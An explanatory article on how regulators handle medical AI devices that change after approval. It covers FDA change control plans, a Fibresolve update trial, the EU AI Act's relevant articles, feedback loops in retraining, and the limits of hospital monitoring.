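Few makers of AI-enabled devices use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study by Dabek and colleagues, who found that of 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said that the barriers remain unidentified.

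There seems to be no public count of plans that allow a device to keep learning. When the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt. A plan may just let engineers release a tested update once a year, so the 43 plans can't be counted as 43 devices that keep learning.

Outsiders also can't always tell what a plan permits. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans and a modification protocol for 83%. They also looked for an impact assessment and a way of notifying users, and found all four elements for 72% of the plans.

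### One update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which IMVARIA developed under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

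The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. When the breathing measurement is missing, the system uses the first version.

Like the original, the new version needed a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly clears) above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior, which meant showing with 95% confidence that neither measure had fallen by more than ten percentage points. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

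| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. It found three more of the 83 cases and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217 patients. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients, which implies that version 2 was correct on about eight of them. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that version 2 is not much worse, but only suggestive evidence that it is better.

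The plan would have tolerated a loss of almost ten points in sensitivity. Since version 1's sensitivity is 41%, a ten-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it finds. A large enough trial could show that a version with a loss just under that limit was "non-inferior".

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison precise, because differences between patients cancel out. But the hospitals and trials collected these cases between 2005 and 2018. The test can show that the update did not damage performance on older cases, but not how well either version handles changes in scanners, patients or treatment since then. For this reason, the FDA asks makers in its guidance how they will supplement or replace older data.

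The test is also too small for rare diseases. More than 200 other interstitial lung diseases can be confused with this one, and the test had only 217 patients to represent them all. An update could misread one of the rarest every time and still pass. In patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, the group in which the disease is hardest to detect, the original and updated versions both found only 11.8% of cases.

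### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers systems ranging from medical devices to software that ranks emergency calls. Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that a medical AI system counts as high-risk if it is a device that needs an outside assessment under EU device law, or a safety component of one. Four of the Act's articles matter most for high-risk systems that change.

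- *Article 15* deals with feedback loops. Developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.
- *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the check before sale, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.
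- *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems.
- *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or ten if someone has died. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

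Article 43 is close to the American approach, but the Act has nothing like the FDA's detailed instructions for writing a plan. Under Article 73, until a provider has informed the authorities of an incident, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This rule is awkward for a learning system because a model that updates itself every hour could destroy evidence of the cause automatically. Its maker would need to save the weights and probably pause learning as soon as someone reports harm.

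Most of these rules do not yet apply in practice. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The delay formally covers the classification of high-risk systems and their main requirements, including Article 15, but the other three articles have little to apply to until that classification takes effect. According to Khan and Saeed, the amendments also let the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

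Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. This spares makers from reassessing every old product at once, but it gives them a reason to put off major improvements.

Some medical products rely on a general-purpose model from another company. Khan and Saeed point out that the supplier may retrain its model and change how the product behaves, even though the hospital has done nothing. A change plan is of little use if the product's maker doesn't know about the change. The maker can prevent this by contract or by using a fixed version of the model.

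### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, doctors give antibiotics, and the patient recovers without developing it. The record now shows a warning and no sepsis, just as it would after a false alarm.

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. The columns show what the hospital's records would contain if treatment prevented deterioration in none, half or all of those 80 patients.

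| | None prevented | Half prevented | All prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Warnings that appear correct | 47% | 24% | 0% |

The model is equally accurate in all three columns, but its measured accuracy falls as it saves more people. In the last column, it saves 80 people and appears useless. An operator who had agreed to withdraw the model when its measured accuracy fell would withdraw it when it was saving the most people.

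Retraining on these records does more damage because the new model learns that patients with the clearest warning signs usually stay well, so it gives them lower risk scores. Doctors then stop treating some of them, and the harm that treatment had been preventing returns. This feedback loop occurs even though the records are accurate and nobody has made a biased decision.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated the effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. They varied how often doctors acted on the models' warnings and how well the treatment worked. They set the models to detect 90% of cases and measured how much specificity fell.

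- A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of specificity after a single retraining.
- A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% if the hospital was already using another model, which predicted kidney injury, when the training data were collected.
- When a hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The ranges are wide because the damage depends on what doctors do, which developers rarely know in advance. The study covered only yes-or-no predictions from intensive care records, so the figures may not apply to other uses. The second result is a particular problem for regulators because one company's model can spoil the training data for another's, and a change plan for a single device will not normally cover the other devices used alongside it.

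The problem is worse for rare events because each missing case matters more. If a complication would affect ten patients a year and a model helps doctors prevent eight cases, next year's training data will contain only two examples, both of the kind the model already misses.

Makers can reduce the damage by recording which warnings doctors saw and what they did next. They can then treat prevented cases as unknown outcomes instead of false alarms, and replay records from before the model came into use. Withholding a random share of warnings would be a cleaner method, but this is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the warnings save lives. A new model can also run silently before doctors see its output, although warnings from other models may still affect the results.

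### Monitoring in hospitals

Change plans and the AI Act both depend on somebody noticing when performance changes. Under the FDA's guidance, makers should explain how they will track harm after each update, find groups of patients for whom the device works less well than before, and decide when to restore an earlier version. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that separate draft FDA guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring devices after sale to detect drift in their data.

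There is little evidence that hospitals can monitor these systems adequately. Naveed and colleagues cite a review of monitoring methods for AI in health care, which found little evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor performance. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a hospital that had checked a model only once would still count.

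The easiest things to monitor are poor substitutes for patients' outcomes. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, explains that some shifts in the data are harmless and some failures cause no detectable shift. For example, a hospital that opens a children's ward will see a large change in its patients' ages, which may not matter. A scanner fault that affects one rare disease will hardly change any average.

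### Events that nobody planned for

A plan written in advance can handle expected drift, such as new scanners or an ageing population, but it is much less useful in an event that nobody foresaw. For example, Fibresolve's test cases predate COVID-19, which can also scar the lungs, and no maker could have listed that disease in a plan in 2018.

However, a plan that covers the remedy does not have to name the event. A maker with permission to retrain a model on recent patients for the same purpose can include survivors of a new disease without a new application, if the tests in the plan still make sense. It will need a new application if the remedy requires a different kind of scan, a new diagnosis in the output or another way of deciding who is really ill. Such changes are fairly likely to be needed in a true black swan, because doctors may not yet agree on what the disease looks like.

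The FDA accepts this limit because it can't judge the safety of a change it knows nothing about. It has to find that, with every change in the plan, the device would be safe and effective or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It believes most changes to a device's purpose would be too difficult to assess in advance, and it wants every modification to be specific enough to test. A plan that allowed the maker to change whatever was necessary in an emergency would give the agency nothing to examine. It would also let a company release its least tested work when doctors would have the most trouble spotting mistakes.

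One objection to reviewing repairs before release is that a known fault stays in use during the review. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 10,000, the device sees 1,000 patients a day, and the review takes 90 days. Nine people will be harmed during the wait. Releasing the repair at once would avoid this harm, but the repair might introduce a new fault that harms one patient in 1,000 and takes 90 days to find, harming 90 people. If the review would catch the new fault, waiting harms fewer people on average only when the chance of that fault is above 10%.

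The chance is probably much lower for a small, well-understood repair, so the objection is strong in that case. But it is reasonable to fear a 10% chance with a retrained neural network, because its errors can appear anywhere. Makers can shorten the wait by including likely kinds of repair in the original plan, though 95% of recent AI devices had no such plan.

Makers also usually have options besides leaving a faulty device in use or repairing it without review. The FDA asks them to say how they will respond to previously unknown risks and whether they can return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the fault, but not if every version has it, as would be likely with a new disease. In that case, the maker can warn hospitals and ask them to stop using the device on the patients affected. Those patients lose any benefit from the device, which matters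 least where doctors have another good way to make the diagnosis.
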